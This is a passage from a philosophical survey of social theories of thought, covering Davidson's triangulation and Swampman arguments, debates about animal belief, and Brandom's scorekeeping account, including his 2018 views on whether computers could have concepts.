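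That shows how communication could provide a use for the idea of error, but for the argument to work, communication must be the only thing that can. Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to show this, and offers an analogy. If you were bolted to the ground, you could tell an object's direction but not its distance. You would need a second position to work that out. Similarly, he suggests, you need a second point of view to get the idea that the world is distinct from your view of it.

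James quotes a later example of Davidson's, in which two creatures without language hide whenever they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as it normally does to a gazelle. Davidson said only that the idea of error *could* arise in conditions like these. He didn't think the example explained how either creature would come to grasp that idea.

### The lifelong solitary

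Davidson held that a Crusoe who had always been alone would have no language and no thoughts. He meant that there would be no fact about what this Crusoe was thinking about, not just that we would struggle to find it out.

Montminy distinguishes a strong community view, on which a thinker must have triangulated with somebody in the past and must still be able to, from a moderate view, on which a thinker need only be able to triangulate. Davidson needs the strong view to rule out that someone who has always been alone could think, but Montminy argues that Davidson's two reasons support the moderate view at best.

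Suppose this Crusoe looks at a banana and says "banana" the day before he first meets Friday, and does exactly the same after the two have discussed bananas. On the strong view, only the later remark is about a banana. Davidson didn't claim that talking to Friday teaches Crusoe to direct his attention outwards, so Crusoe may respond to bananas just as he did before. The only difference is then that he has talked with Friday. Montminy can't see why that should matter, since even before the meeting an interpreter who turned up could have found the common cause.

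A banknote's past makes it genuine because a note is a promise, and it matters who issued it. Davidson's causal account contains no similar explanation of why Crusoe's past should matter.

The argument about error faces a more straightforward objection. Ana could have walked round the table herself. From the door she thinks it is a table, from the far side she finds a packing case, and she knows that tables don't turn into packing cases. Ludwig's own example is a man on a hillside who turns out, from closer up, to be a small withered tree. Montminy describes three ways in which a solitary creature might discover a mistake:

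- It compares two impressions of the same thing. A stick half in water looks bent, and from another angle it looks straight.
- It finds an exception to a generalisation. Every stone thrown into the pond has sunk, but today the pond is frozen and the stone bounces.
- It imagines another point of view. A distant horse seems to have three legs, but it might seem to have four from the side.

In the last of these, an imagined point of view takes the place of Davidson's second person. According to O'Madagain, the German philosopher Edmund Husserl also connected our grasp of objectivity with other people, but he reasoned from the possible perspectives on an object rather than from conversation.

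Ludwig grants that the creature in his example could correct its belief about the hillside without thinking about beliefs at all. But if it has the concept of belief, it has an obvious use for that concept, and step 5 denies that a solitary creature could have a use for it. Ludwig also thinks step 4 may require too much. We usually judge which concepts people have by what they can do now, not by how they became able to do it. By that standard, a creature would only need to be able to use the idea of error in conversation, even if it had never had a conversation.

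### Would two creatures be any better off?

The most important objection to the argument about content is that it seems to apply to pairs as well as to a lone thinker. The table caused both Ana's remark and Ben's, but so did the carpenter who made it and the lamp that lights the room. In Ludwig's example, two people on a sofa exclaim at the same moment while watching the news. The picture on the screen caused both exclamations, but so did the signal from the studio and the events on the other side of the world. Choosing the nearest shared cause doesn't help, because that would be the light just in front of the screen.

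The causes also need sorting into types. Ana and Ben might both be responding to tables, or to anything that is either a table or a packing case under a cloth. Davidson himself gave the natural answer, that people find tables similar to one another and don't think in such odd categories. Ludwig replies that this relies on facts about our psychology, when the argument was supposed to start from facts that don't involve minds. The answer also assumes that other thinkers find the same things similar as we do, and a creature that could sense magnetic fields might not.

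Davidson's defenders could say that an inborn tendency to group things is a fact about behaviour and so doesn't presuppose thought. This may answer Ludwig, but it doesn't help the social view. A solitary creature has such tendencies too, and if they can fix what two creatures are responding to, it's unclear why they couldn't fix what one is responding to.

Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, defends Davidson by combining the two arguments. She distinguishes the *distance problem* (is Ana responding to the table or to the light at her eyes?) from the *aspect problem* (is she responding to the object's being a table, its being brown, or its being furniture?). She uses the term "primitive triangulation" for cases like two lions stalking the same gazelle while watching each other. She thinks this interaction can make it true that the lions are responding to something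 out in the world. But primitive triangulation doesn't give them a concept of a gazelle, because any two things have endless properties in common.

Verheggen argues that speakers themselves must determine which things count as similar if the aspect problem is to be solved. To do this, they must distinguish what seems similar to them from what is similar, which requires a grasp of objectivity. Two speakers can have this grasp because they can disagree and then settle the disagreement in a way that doesn't depend on either one's word, whereas a solitary creature has only its own judgment to go on.

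Her example, from the book discussed in the exchange, is a blackberry bush. Suppose a solitary creature returns to a bush where it has always found berries and finds none. The berries may be gone, or the creature may have taken a wrong turn and reached a different bush. Whichever it decides will be right by its own judgment. But if two people disagree about the bush, neither can settle the matter just by deciding.

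Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, responds with a thought experiment about Robin, a physical duplicate of you formed by chance from sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island. Robin wakes up and does everything you would do there. She appears to look for food, curse when a bush is empty and arrange rocks into the word "HELP". (Ludwig says "appears" to avoid assuming that she thinks.) You could interpret her exactly as you would interpret yourself. But suppose a radically different interpretation also fits everything she does, so that nothing fixes what she means. Now suppose that Friday, a duplicate of your best friend, forms on the other side of the island. A similarly strange interpretation will fit him. When the two meet and argue about blackberries, the two strange interpretations should fit together as well as the two ordinary ones.

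Montminy offers an interpretation of this kind, on which "banana" means *a stimulation that comes from a banana* and "is ripe" means *is a stimulation that comes from a ripe thing*. He argues that wherever there is a banana there is also such a stimulation, if we count those too faint to notice. So "This banana is ripe" is true in the same circumstances on this interpretation as on the ordinary one. It doesn't help if Crusoe says that he and Friday are responding to a common cause, because we can reinterpret "common cause" in the same way. Montminy concludes that triangulation doesn't solve the distance problem for anybody. But nobody infers from this that Ana and Ben have no thoughts, and he sees no better reason to infer it about a solitary Crusoe.

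Verheggen answers that Ludwig has misunderstood the project. Ludwig imagines an observer who watches Robin, then watches the pair, and asks whether the behaviour alone fixes what anybody means. She thinks no neutral description of this kind could explain meaning, and that one can give an account of it only "from within". She also thinks Ludwig begs the question by giving Robin sounds that we can easily interpret as English without explaining how Robin could have come to mean anything by them.

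Ludwig objects that Verheggen describes her solitary creature as noticing and deciding things, so it must already be able to think. Verheggen replies that she grants it thoughts only for the sake of argument. She then tries to show that it couldn't have the concept of objectivity, and therefore couldn't have had thoughts after all. No such problem arises if we grant thoughts to two people who talk to each other.

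This is a legitimate way to argue, but it depends entirely on the claim that two people can settle a question objectively and one can't. Ludwig points out that wrong decisions have consequences. If the solitary creature decides that it took a wrong turn, it can go back and take the other path, and it may find no bush there. It could explain this away as well, but so could two people who both wanted to. Ben won't change his mind merely because Ana wants him to, but the bush won't grow berries because she wants it to either. Ana and Ben's agreement that it is the same bush doesn't make it so, just as a village's verdict doesn't turn a cow into a horse. Something has to make the correctness of their joint verdict depend on the bush, and Verheggen doesn't explain why it couldn't do this for a single creature's verdict.

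Ludwig and Verheggen also disagree about whether anything has to fix the contents of thoughts. Ludwig notes that Davidson assumes that something does, and that the alternative is to treat intentionality as basic, something that no other facts explain. Verheggen replies that philosophers shouldn't give up on an explanation too soon. This is a good reason to keep looking for an explanation, but it isn't evidence that one exists, let alone that it involves other people.

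### Does perception already reach the table?

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the American philosopher Tyler Burge argues that perception represents objects in the world, in many animals as well as in people, and that this requires no concept of objectivity. He rejects the view that a creature responds only to stimulation of its own body until it interacts with someone else. Much of his case rests on perceptual constancy. As Ana walks towards the table, its image on her retina grows, but she doesn't see the table growing. Its colour looks much the same to her in sunlight and lamplight. Her visual system treats very different patterns of light as coming from one unchanging thing. According to Burge, vision scientists explain this by supposing that the system represents the thing and not the light.

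Montminy considers an objection of this type on behalf of his Crusoe, and adds that some constancies may be present at birth. He replies that Crusoe might still be responding to a very long list of alternatives, such as this pattern of light, or that one, or that smell, or that texture. The list includes anything that gets Crusoe to say "banana", so constancy doesn't rule out this possibility.

The reply shows only that the list is consistent with Crusoe's behaviour, which is a weak test. The patterns on the list have little in common except that they usually come from bananas. Bananas therefore explain well, and the list poorly, why Crusoe groups the patterns together and why he reaches out his hand afterwards. If explanations of this kind can determine what a perception is about, as Burge thinks, then a solitary creature can perceive bananas and the distance problem is no special threat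 to it. Someone who demands that the facts exclude every rival interpretation won't accept this, but Montminy's reinterpretation of "banana" suggests that Ana and Ben couldn't meet that demand either.

Burge's criticism doesn't refute the argument about error, because Davidson could accept that animals perceive objects and still deny that they have beliefs. Davidson allows that a creature may discriminate between colours and shapes, learn, and generalise to new cases without having beliefs. He thinks such a creature doesn't grasp the difference between what is believed and what is true.

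### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Few of Davidson's critics accept that a creature needs the concept of belief to have beliefs. Montminy suggests a weaker requirement, that a believer must tend to change its representations appropriately when it gets new evidence. The hare hunter does this when it leaves the bare hillside for the riverbank. Montminy also thinks that the argument from surprise uses "surprise" in two senses. If surprise is just a change of belief together with a startled reaction, perhaps every believer can be surprised, but surprise doesn't require a belief about a belief. If surprise does require such a belief, we have no reason to think that every believer can be surprised.

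In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies asks what Davidson could mean by "the concept of belief". On a demanding reading, it is the understanding that other people can have false beliefs, which psychologists have traditionally thought children develop at about four. But a child of two or three can say that she thinks the ball is under the bed, and it is hard to deny that she has a belief about the ball. If the traditional view is right, she has that belief without having the concept of belief. Some researchers think that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If those researchers are right, the concept doesn't require language. On either view, one of Davidson's premises is false.

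On a lenient reading, having the concept just means appreciating that things may not be as one takes them to be. Roskies thinks Davidson probably meant this, since he treats surprise as the sign of it. But infants look longer at events that violate their expectations. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen one after the other, and they looked longer if the screen came down to show only one. Roskies concludes that surprise doesn't depend on language. Davidson could answer that the infants are startled but have no thoughts about their earlier beliefs. That may be true, since a long look is weak evidence of what an infant is thinking, but then surprise is no longer a sign of the concept, and he offered no other sign except speech.

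Roskies also doubts that triangulation could give anybody the idea of an objective world. Ana can treat Ben as a second point of view on the table only if she already takes him to be part of the world and not just part of how things seem to her. Even if another creature did help, it isn't obvious why that creature would have to talk. Hunting or building something together might work just as well.

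### Animals without language

Davidson's opponents often cite Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up the wrong tree. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is up that tree. Davidson replied that such explanations can be useful without being true. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might do well to suppose that a missile *wants* to destroy an aeroplane, but they would be wrong, because it was the people who built the missile who had that desire. Davidson admits that animals behave in far more varied ways than missiles, and that we often have no better way to explain what they do.

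Couto describes two further reasons Davidson gave for doubt. The first is that behavior doesn't show fine distinctions between beliefs. Suppose a dog called Fido wags his tail because his owner, who is the president of the United States, is home. It seems odd to say that Fido believes the president is home, but nothing he does shows that he thinks of the man as his owner rather than as the president. The second is that beliefs come in groups. To believe that his owner is home, Fido would need other beliefs about owners and homes, and he can't tell us whether he has them.

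Neither reason shows that Fido has no beliefs. Ludwig compares beliefs to temperatures, which are real even though we can report the same one as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Likewise, several of our sentences might describe Fido's state equally well because our concepts make finer distinctions than his. Roskies adds that even if beliefs must have precise contents and sentences do too, it doesn't follow that only creatures with sentences have beliefs, since something other than sentences might also have precise contents.

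Davidson discusses an animal that has spent nearly its whole life alone. Arthur, invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss, is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth alone, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. He has no language. One day he finds a metal that he can't hammer into shape even after heating it. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complains that Weiss's description already assumes that Arthur has a mind, but he agrees that *if* Arthur is surprised, then Arthur has beliefs and has reflected on them. So to deny that Arthur thinks, Davidson has to deny that Arthur is surprised. Arthur's behaviour gives no reason to deny it, and Davidson said he couldn't prove the general principle that only communicators can grasp error.

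Couto thinks that most readers have misunderstood Davidson on animals. On her reading, he thought we could never confirm that creatures without language think, but he didn't deny that they do. She points out that, when discussing some monkeys, he said he wasn't arguing that they lacked beliefs. Her own example is young vervet monkeys, which give the wrong alarm calls and improve after adults appear to correct them. According to Couto, we can't tell by observation whether the adults recognise a mistake or merely change the young monkeys' habits.

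She considers the objection that this would make us sceptics about people too, because Davidson thought that more than one interpretation always fits a speaker. She answers that we could in principle redescribe an animal's behaviour without mentioning reasons, but that we can't do this for somebody who talks. She admits that some readers will find this unconvincing.

If Couto is right, Davidson's remarks about animals don't support the constitutive claim, since they concern only what we can confirm, not which creatures can think. But her reading is hard to reconcile with his words. "Rational Animals" states its thesis as "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language", and its last line is that only communicators have rationality. Verheggen also quotes Davidson as saying that the problem isn't *verifying* what the solitary creature responds to, because there is no answer to verify.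 He seems to have believed the constitutive claim while admitting that he had not proved it.

### Swampman

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson says Swampman can't recognise anybody, because it has never met anybody. It can't mean anything by "house", because it never learned the word. He concludes that it has no thoughts at all.

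On this view, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a thinker may not think, because it may lack the right causal history. What the copy is made of doesn't matter. Davidson says in a footnote that an object created accidentally or artificially could think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire the right causal history. He doesn't say how much time, but after a week Swampman will have seen houses, talked about them and disagreed with people about them.

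Swampman is also an odd sort of copy, because it resembles Davidson by pure luck. A deliberate replica of Davidson would say "house" because Davidson had learned to say it around houses. The Swampman example doesn't settle whether a copy can inherit such a history or has to acquire its own, and the same question arises for trained computer programs.

The verdict on Swampman is also hard to reconcile with Davidson's usual approach to meaning, which was to ask what an interpreter could work out from a speaker's behaviour and surroundings. An interpreter would have no more trouble with Swampman than with Davidson. Ludwig's Robin has the same kind of origin as Swampman. Ludwig grants that a few of her words would fail to refer, such as the names of people she has never met, but he doesn't think it follows that everything else she says is meaningless.

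Even if Davidson was right about Swampman, Swampman lacks a history with houses as well as with people, so the story supports only a need for *some* causal history. Montminy notes that someone could accept this and still hold that a lifelong solitary could think. Suppose Swampman had walked out of the swamp onto an uninhabited island. After twenty years, it would have a long history with the island's trees and tides, and would have built several shelters and abandoned the ones that leaked. Davidson would have to say that it still wasn't thinking about any of these things. A lack of history could no longer explain why, so he would need the triangulation arguments.

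## Brandom's scorekeeping: thought as a status that others recognise

While Davidson brought in a second creature to settle which object a thought is about, the American philosopher Robert Brandom brings in other people to explain how a thought binds the person who has it. In his view, someone who judges that a coin is copper takes on a commitment, much as someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport does, and commitments exist only where people hold one another to account. He set this out in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and has since developed it as a reading of Hegel.

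Brandom starts from Kant. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he credits Kant with seeing that judgments differ from the responses of merely natural creatures because we are responsible for our judgments. On this view, having a belief depends partly on one's standing, as owing money does, and not just on what is going on in one's head. Brandom has to explain where the standards for this responsibility come from, and he rejects two obvious answers.

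### Neither explicit rules nor regular habits

Brandom objects that treating the standards as rules that people could write down leads to a regress. Philosophers usually credit this point to Wittgenstein, but Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, notes that it is Lewis Carroll's, as Brandom acknowledges. In Carroll's story from 1895, Achilles shows a tortoise an argument from two premises, A and B, to a conclusion, Z. The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept a rule, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still not Z. It wants another rule, D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. However many rules Achilles adds, the tortoise needs one more to get to Z.

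At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without consulting a rule, and there has to be a right and a wrong way to do so. Some norms must therefore exist in what people do before anyone states them.

*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) gives the usual reason for denying that a norm is just a pattern in what people do. Any finite run of behaviour fits infinitely many norms, as a finite list of sums fits both plus and quus. Philosophers call this the gerrymandering objection, because we can redraw the pattern to include or exclude whatever we like. Suppose a bank clerk counts out the right money 999 times and the wrong money once. She may have slipped while counting, or she may have correctly followed a rule with an odd exception. Her behaviour includes the wrong count as much as the others, so we can leave it out of the pattern only if we already know that it was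 a mistake.

Brandom looks for norms in how people treat one another's behaviour. They accept some of what others do, challenge some of it and refuse to let some of it count. The clerk has made a mistake because the people she deals with hold her to the right amount.

### Keeping score on a penny

Brandom compares a conversation to a game in which every player keeps score on everyone, including themselves. The score consists of commitments, which are what a speaker's claims bind them to, and entitlements, which are the commitments they have a right to. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. For Brandom, understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle them to it and what is incompatible with it.

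Suppose Ruth takes a British penny dated 2005 out of a drawer and says, "This coin is copper." Most people who know what copper is would keep a score for her along these lines:

- **Commitments:** the coin is made of metal, it conducts electricity, and it will melt at about 1,085 degrees Celsius.
- **Ruled out:** the coin is steel, and a magnet will pick it up.
- **What would entitle her to the claim:** a chemical test, long experience of handling metals, the word of a metallurgist, or another claim she is entitled to and from which this one follows.

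Two people hear her. Sam thinks all pennies are copper. He also keeps goldfish and knows that copper can poison them. Joan knows nothing about fish, but she knows that the Royal Mint has made pennies from copper-plated steel since 1992, and she has seen the date on the coin.

| | Sam's score for Ruth | Joan's score for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Further commitments | The coin doesn't belong in a fish tank | The coin isn't an ordinary 2005 penny |
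| Is she entitled to her claim? | Yes, because it's a penny | No, because of the date |
| Does the hearer accept it too? | Yes, and if anyone asks Sam why, he can refer them to Ruth | No |

Sam and Joan keep different scores because they add different beliefs to the same remark. Joan can also say that Ruth believes *of this steel disc* that it is copper. Joan is separating what Ruth takes to be true from what is true, at least as Joan sees it. She doesn't mean that Ruth thinks steel is copper, and Ruth wouldn't describe her own belief that way. Every scorekeeper does this from their own point of view, so no verdict is final, not even the majority's. If Joan is the only person in her village who knows about steel pennies, she can score the whole village as wrong. This is how *Making It Explicit* tries to avoid implying that a village can turn a cow into a horse by calling it one.

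Joan now holds a magnet over the penny, and the penny jumps up to it. Ruth sees this too, so she has two incompatible commitments and ought to give one up. If she says, "It's only plated," Sam should change his score too, since his right to repeat the claim came from her.

For Brandom, the meaning of "copper" is its place in this network of consequences, conflicts and reasons. A parrot might squawk "copper" at copper objects more reliably than Ruth can identify them. But the squawk doesn't commit the parrot to anything, and the parrot can't treat it as a reason for anything else. Brandom would say that the parrot can label copper but lacks the concept.

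### Does being bound require someone else to do the binding?

All of this describes how people talk. To support the social view, Brandom also needs to show that thought is normative and that norms require other people.

Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. He argues that commitment and entitlement can't be analogous to obligation and permission, although Brandom claims they are. Ruth, for example, is committed to the coin's being copper without being entitled to it, whereas someone obliged to pay a bill is normally permitted to pay it. And when we say that Ruth's claim commits her to the coin's conducting electricity, we may mean only that the coin conducts electricity if her claim is true, which would be a fact about copper that no one needs to enforce.

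Even if we grant Brandom the norms, he still has to show that they require other people. *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism* (Brandom, 1999) begins that argument with Kant's view that rational beings are bound only by rules they have accepted. This view risks making the binding empty, because if whatever I later count as keeping my commitment does keep it, I never bound myself to anything. Wittgenstein's diarist had the same problem, since whatever seemed right to the diarist was right.

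Brandom finds the solution in Hegel, who divides the authority between the speaker and others. You decide whether to promise a friend a lift to the airport, but once you have promised, you don't decide whether leaving her at a bus stop counts as keeping your word. Brandom treats "That metal is molybdenum" in the same way. The speaker chooses whether to say it, and others administer what it commits the speaker to: "I commit myself, but then *they* hold me to it." *The Space of Reasons* reproduces a review of his later book *A Spirit of Trust* (2019) that quotes a similar example about copper, in which those the speaker recognises as experts on metals administer the claim.

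The argument shows that Ruth can't decide on her own what her claim commits her to. But it doesn't follow that other people must help decide it. The penny jumped to the magnet whatever Ruth thought, and would have done so even if she had been alone in the house.

Brandom himself describes this kind of correction in his account of what Hegel called experience. We reach some judgments by inference, and perception forces others on us. When they conflict, we have to change something, and these changes develop our concepts. Such a conflict doesn't require a second person. Ruth infers from the colour of the coin that a magnet won't attract it, and then sees that it does. The hare hunter infers that there are hares on the hillside, and then sees a bare slope.

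Brandom could reply that the magnet shows only that the penny sticks to it. Whether this counts against Ruth depends on what "copper" rules out, and the magnet test can't establish that. This is a good reply, but the experts aren't free to decide what "copper" rules out either. Brandom says that those who hold a speaker to a commitment are responsible to its content as much as the speaker is. So their verdicts can be wrong, and something other than their verdicts must make them wrong. Brandom thinks content comes from the whole process of negotiation, in which nobody has the last word. But any actual negotiation is finite, so Blackburn's objection to Kripke's community applies here too. If a finite negotiation can fix a content, a long history of dealing with magnets and coins, without other people, might also fix one.

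In the 2018 lectures, Brandom describes alternatives to a social account. He says the system that gives states their content could be a community, as Hegel thought, or an individual agent whose beliefs and aims make sense of its behaviour. He also says the American pragmatists traced norms to processes of selection, including evolution and individual learning, and he considers Millikan's work the most sophisticated modern version of this idea. He prefers the social account for thought that can enter into reasoning. But a creature can learn alone, so he needs an argument that this kind of selection couldn't produce the norms such thought requires.

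### Recognition among chess players

Brandom uses Hegel's notion of recognition to explain why a thinker needs other people. To recognise someone, in this sense, is to treat them as able to take on commitments and answer for those commitments. Brandom illustrates this with chess. I can choose to recognise as a good player anyone who knows the legal moves, or only grandmasters. But I can't choose whether those people recognise me as a good player. I'll qualify easily if my standard is low, but may never qualify if it is high. By choosing whom to recognise, I set up a community and give its members the authority to decide whether I belong to it.

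He thinks that being a self, someone who can know things and act on reasons, has the same structure. You are a self if those you treat as selves treat you as one in return.

The example describes membership well, but it is less convincing about skill. A woman who learns chess from a book, plays only against a computer and beats programs that grandmasters lose to is a good player, even if nobody has ever recognised her as one. Anyone who later denied it would be wrong. Recognition can make her a club member or give her a title. The example doesn't show whether thinking is more like holding a title or more like playing well, which is the question at issue.

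Comparing assertion with a move in a game also favours the social view from the start. The rules of chess are whatever players accept as the rules, so breaking one is an offence only against the players. But you can find out alone that you are using a tool badly, because a chisel held the wrong way round won't cut. If the concept of copper is partly a tool for sorting metals, someone can use it badly without breaking anybody's rules.

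In *Recollection and Recognition*, Brandom (2019) uses Hegel's Master to explain what goes wrong when recognition runs in only one direction. The Master claims authority over others but admits no responsibility to anyone, and Brandom argues that he therefore can't commit himself to anything. Anyone who makes a judgment becomes liable to being wrong, and a Master who answered to nothing couldn't be wrong. This is a good point about the Master, but it doesn't apply to the hunter, which claims authority over nobody and gives up its expectations when the hillside is bare.

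Brandom has also come to require more of the person who has the commitment. In *Making It Explicit* he tried to see how far he could get with only the idea of being *held* responsible. He compared a commitment to taking the Queen's shilling, a coin that made any man who accepted it a recruit, whether or not he understood what he was doing. In the 2019 lectures he says that for full responsibility, somebody must attribute the commitment, the person must acknowledge it, and each must recognise the other's authority to do so. This fits full agency better than the shilling does, since nobody can answer for a belief they don't know they have, but it also demands more of the participants before they can take on any commitments.

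### How could the first scorekeepers have norms?

Joan seems to need a thought about copper to score Ruth as committed to the claim that the coin is copper. If such thoughts exist only because people keep score, nobody could have started keeping score. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* presents avoiding this circularity as Brandom's central task. He has to identify the attitudes that create norms without tacitly relying on what those attitudes are about. If he identifies them by behaviour alone, the gerrymandering objection applies to the scorekeepers.

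*Making It Explicit* illustrates the difficulty with an imagined community that has no language. People there may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree, and the others beat anyone who goes in without one. The beatings make it look as though there is a norm. But they are a finite run of behaviour too, and people can beat the wrong person. To call that a mistake, we need a norm for beating. Brandom then imagines that those who enter without a leaf instead lose their right to attend the weekly festival. This penalty treats them as having done wrong rather than only hurting them, but it explains one norm by another, since we can ask what makes it wrong for them to attend the festival.

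Brandom accepts this. He doesn't think that anyone can describe the practice completely without normative words. He starts from norms and tries to use them to explain *content*, rather than building the norms out of non-normative behaviour. *Normativity*, a paper comparing him with Wittgenstein, describes this as the promise of a reductive programme, in which we can understand assertion through attributed commitments and entitlements. The moves that Wittgenstein's norms govern, by contrast, seem to have content already. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* finds the same ambition to treat the social norm as a primitive concept in a theory of meaning, and calls the book's opening chapter one of its most unsatisfactory parts.

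The recognition model helps with part of the problem because it doesn't need a first recogniser who already had the authority to recognise others. Two people who marry become spouses at the same time, so neither has to be one first. In the same way, according to Brandom, two creatures that recognise each other acquire their authority together. Each one's claim to authority has only a "virtual" existence until the other returns the recognition.

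However, two people who marry understand what they are agreeing to. Brandom's creatures have to be able to treat one another as having authority before either of them has any, and treating someone that way already looks like a state that is about something. Two animals that merely defer to each other at a waterhole haven't recognised each other in his sense, or at least their behaviour doesn't show that they have.

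Brandom might do better with a more gradual account. He allows that some animals treat one another's behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate without distinguishing commitments from entitlements. Simple norms of this kind could have existed long before anybody kept score on claims, and the first scorekeepers could have relied on them. That would remove the historical puzzle of how scorekeeping could have started, but it wouldn't explain why these simple norms are norms at all. If Brandom says that they are basic, his opponents can say the same about the norms of a solitary thinker.

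### Enough for content, but is it necessary?

Griffin accepts much of Brandom's theory but rejects the claim that only language users have states that are about anything. He agrees that a state has its content because of its role in inference. He also agrees that the practice of asking one another for reasons is *sufficient* to give a community's members states with content, but he thinks it is a mistake to say that content *requires* such practices. He finds places where Brandom acknowledges that the practices could be sufficient without being necessary, but no attempt to show that they are necessary. Griffin objects to the requirement of language, not to a requirement of other people as such, and he leaves open how much of the scorekeeping model would survive without the language requirement.

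Brandom could say that he aimed only at sufficient conditions, and *Making It Explicit* does open by describing its aim that way, as an inquiry into the most sophisticated sort of intentionality. Griffin replies that most of the book sets out necessary conditions, and that these apply to ordinary perception and action as well as to speech. He also accuses Brandom of repeatedly inferring what a creature needs to *be* in a state from what we need to *ascribe* it. For example, Joan needs a language to say what Ruth believes, but it doesn't follow that Ruth needs one to believe it.

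Griffin gives the example of a dog that has beliefs about where a rabbit is. The dog can't handle conditionals or words like "all" and "necessarily", and without them it may be unable to hold many beliefs about rabbits. But he thinks that if believing a rabbit is behind the hedge required a command of logic, many humans would struggle to qualify as believing it. He adds that experienced human hunters are often very bad at explaining what they are doing, so skill at something differs from skill at giving reasons for it. He also cites the philosopher Robert Kirk's 1967 thought experiment about a species of ingenious engineers with no language or social life. This is a purer case than the dog, which lives among people and other dogs. If Kirk's engineers could test a bridge, find a weak joint and replace it, they would be reasoning without anyone who could hold them accountable.

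Brandom's 2018 lectures contain an argument that could bear on these cases. He describes a park sign that showed the outline of a Scottish terrier with a red line through it. His young son wanted to know whether it meant no Scotties, no dogs, no pets or no animals. Unlike a sentence, a picture can't indicate how general it is meant to be. The dog's state may be indefinite in the same way, since chasing a rabbit doesn't settle whether the dog thinks of it as a rabbit or as small fast prey. This is a good reason to think that language gives thoughts a definiteness they would otherwise lack. But that definiteness comes from what sentences can do, and Brandom would need a further argument to show that a creature couldn't have states structured like sentences unless others kept score on them.

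Griffin also suggests that scorekeeping may not need language. He describes a study that James Gould reported in 1984, in which researchers trained honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. The bees flew back to the hive and danced to show where the food was, but no others set out. When the researchers towed the platform to the far shore, the dancers recruited many others. In Brandom's terms, the bees in the hive scored the dancers as committed to there being food on the lake and declined to take on that commitment themselves. Griffin doesn't rest his case on this interpretation, and an experiment that Wray and colleagues published in 2008 weakens it, since they found no sign that bees reject dances for food on a lake. Animals that keep track of rank support his suggestion better, although that doesn't amount to tracking who has a right to say what.

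This dispute is partly about words. If a belief is by definition something for which others can demand reasons, then neither the dog nor Kirk's engineers have beliefs. Griffin thinks Brandom reaches his conclusion in roughly this way. The phrase "discursive intentionality" at first suggests the thoughts of those who can talk about their beliefs, but by the end it covers everyone who has beliefs at all. Brandom does credit animals with "practical intentionality", the skilful directedness of a foraging orangutan or a stalking predator, and doesn't regard them as mere mechanisms. He would say the same about the hare hunter. But this concedes less than it seems to, because he also finds a simple form of practical intentionality in radar-guided missiles.

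### What Brandom said about apes and computers in 2018

*From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle* (Frápolli and Wischin, 2019) contains an interview from 28 July 2018 in which Brandom discusses whether apes or computers could have concepts. He said that a "sharp, bright line" separates creatures that have concepts from creatures that don't. He accepted that the psychologist Michael Tomasello had shown that norms govern how some primates interact. But he said that to have concepts, a group must also distinguish commitments from entitlements, treat one claim as having consequences for others, and let its members acquire entitlements from one another's testimony. Brandom had no doubt that apes don't do this, and said that Tomasello agreed.

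That judgment was about what apes do, not what they could learn. In his lectures of the same year, Brandom said we don't yet know which non-human creatures can move from labelling things to describing them, and asked whether anyone had ever tried to teach a primate to use "if".

He saw no barrier in principle for computers. The American philosopher John Searle had argued that a machine without consciousness couldn't have real intelligence. Brandom rejected this, because in his view having concepts doesn't depend on being able to feel. Nor did it matter to him that computers aren't alive or that they have an off switch. He separated two things that a computer might do:

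- **Join our practices.** A computer might become a participant in human conversation, using words that people have already made meaningful.
- **Start a practice of its own.** A group of computers might interact in such a way that their messages to one another had content independently of any dealings with us.

He thought it would be much harder for computers to start a practice than to join ours, but saw no reason why either should be impossible. In his view, computers were already "second-class members" of the human community, because people rely on them to report things that people can't observe for themselves.

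The biggest obstacle Brandom named was non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a good inference without showing that any of the premises were false. "It's a penny, so it's copper" might be a reasonable inference for someone who knows only old pennies. It stops being reasonable once they learn that the coin dates from 2005. Almost any everyday inference has countless possible exceptions, and nobody could check them all, so a reasoner has to ignore nearly everything it knows until something makes that knowledge relevant. Brandom thought this ability was very hard to build into a machine, and he wasn't sure that neural networks were suited to it.

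That is how it looked in 2018, before language models could hold a conversation on almost any subject. Brandom presented it as a technical difficulty and said it remained to be seen whether neural networks would overcome it. His theory doesn't depend on their failing. Even if a machine handled exceptions as well as people do, he would credit it with concepts only if it also undertook commitments and attributed them to others.

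He also said that the participants could be either separate computers or programs running on a single machine. So he requires more than one party, but they can share a body. The hare hunter's eyes sometimes contradict what it has inferred, but Brandom could deny that its eyes and its inferences are two parties, because neither treats the other as answerable for anything. An engineer could perhaps build a single learner in which one part makes claims and another challenges them and records which survive. Brandom's theory doesn't make clear whether this would be one thinker or a small community.

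## Conversation and correction: how others might make a mind rational

Brandom starts with people who already hold one another to their claims, and he doesn't try to explain that practice in terms of anything simpler. In *When Minds Converse* (2025), the Irish philosopher Pettit starts with creatures that have beliefs and desires but don't yet talk, and he asks what would happen to their minds if they began to talk.

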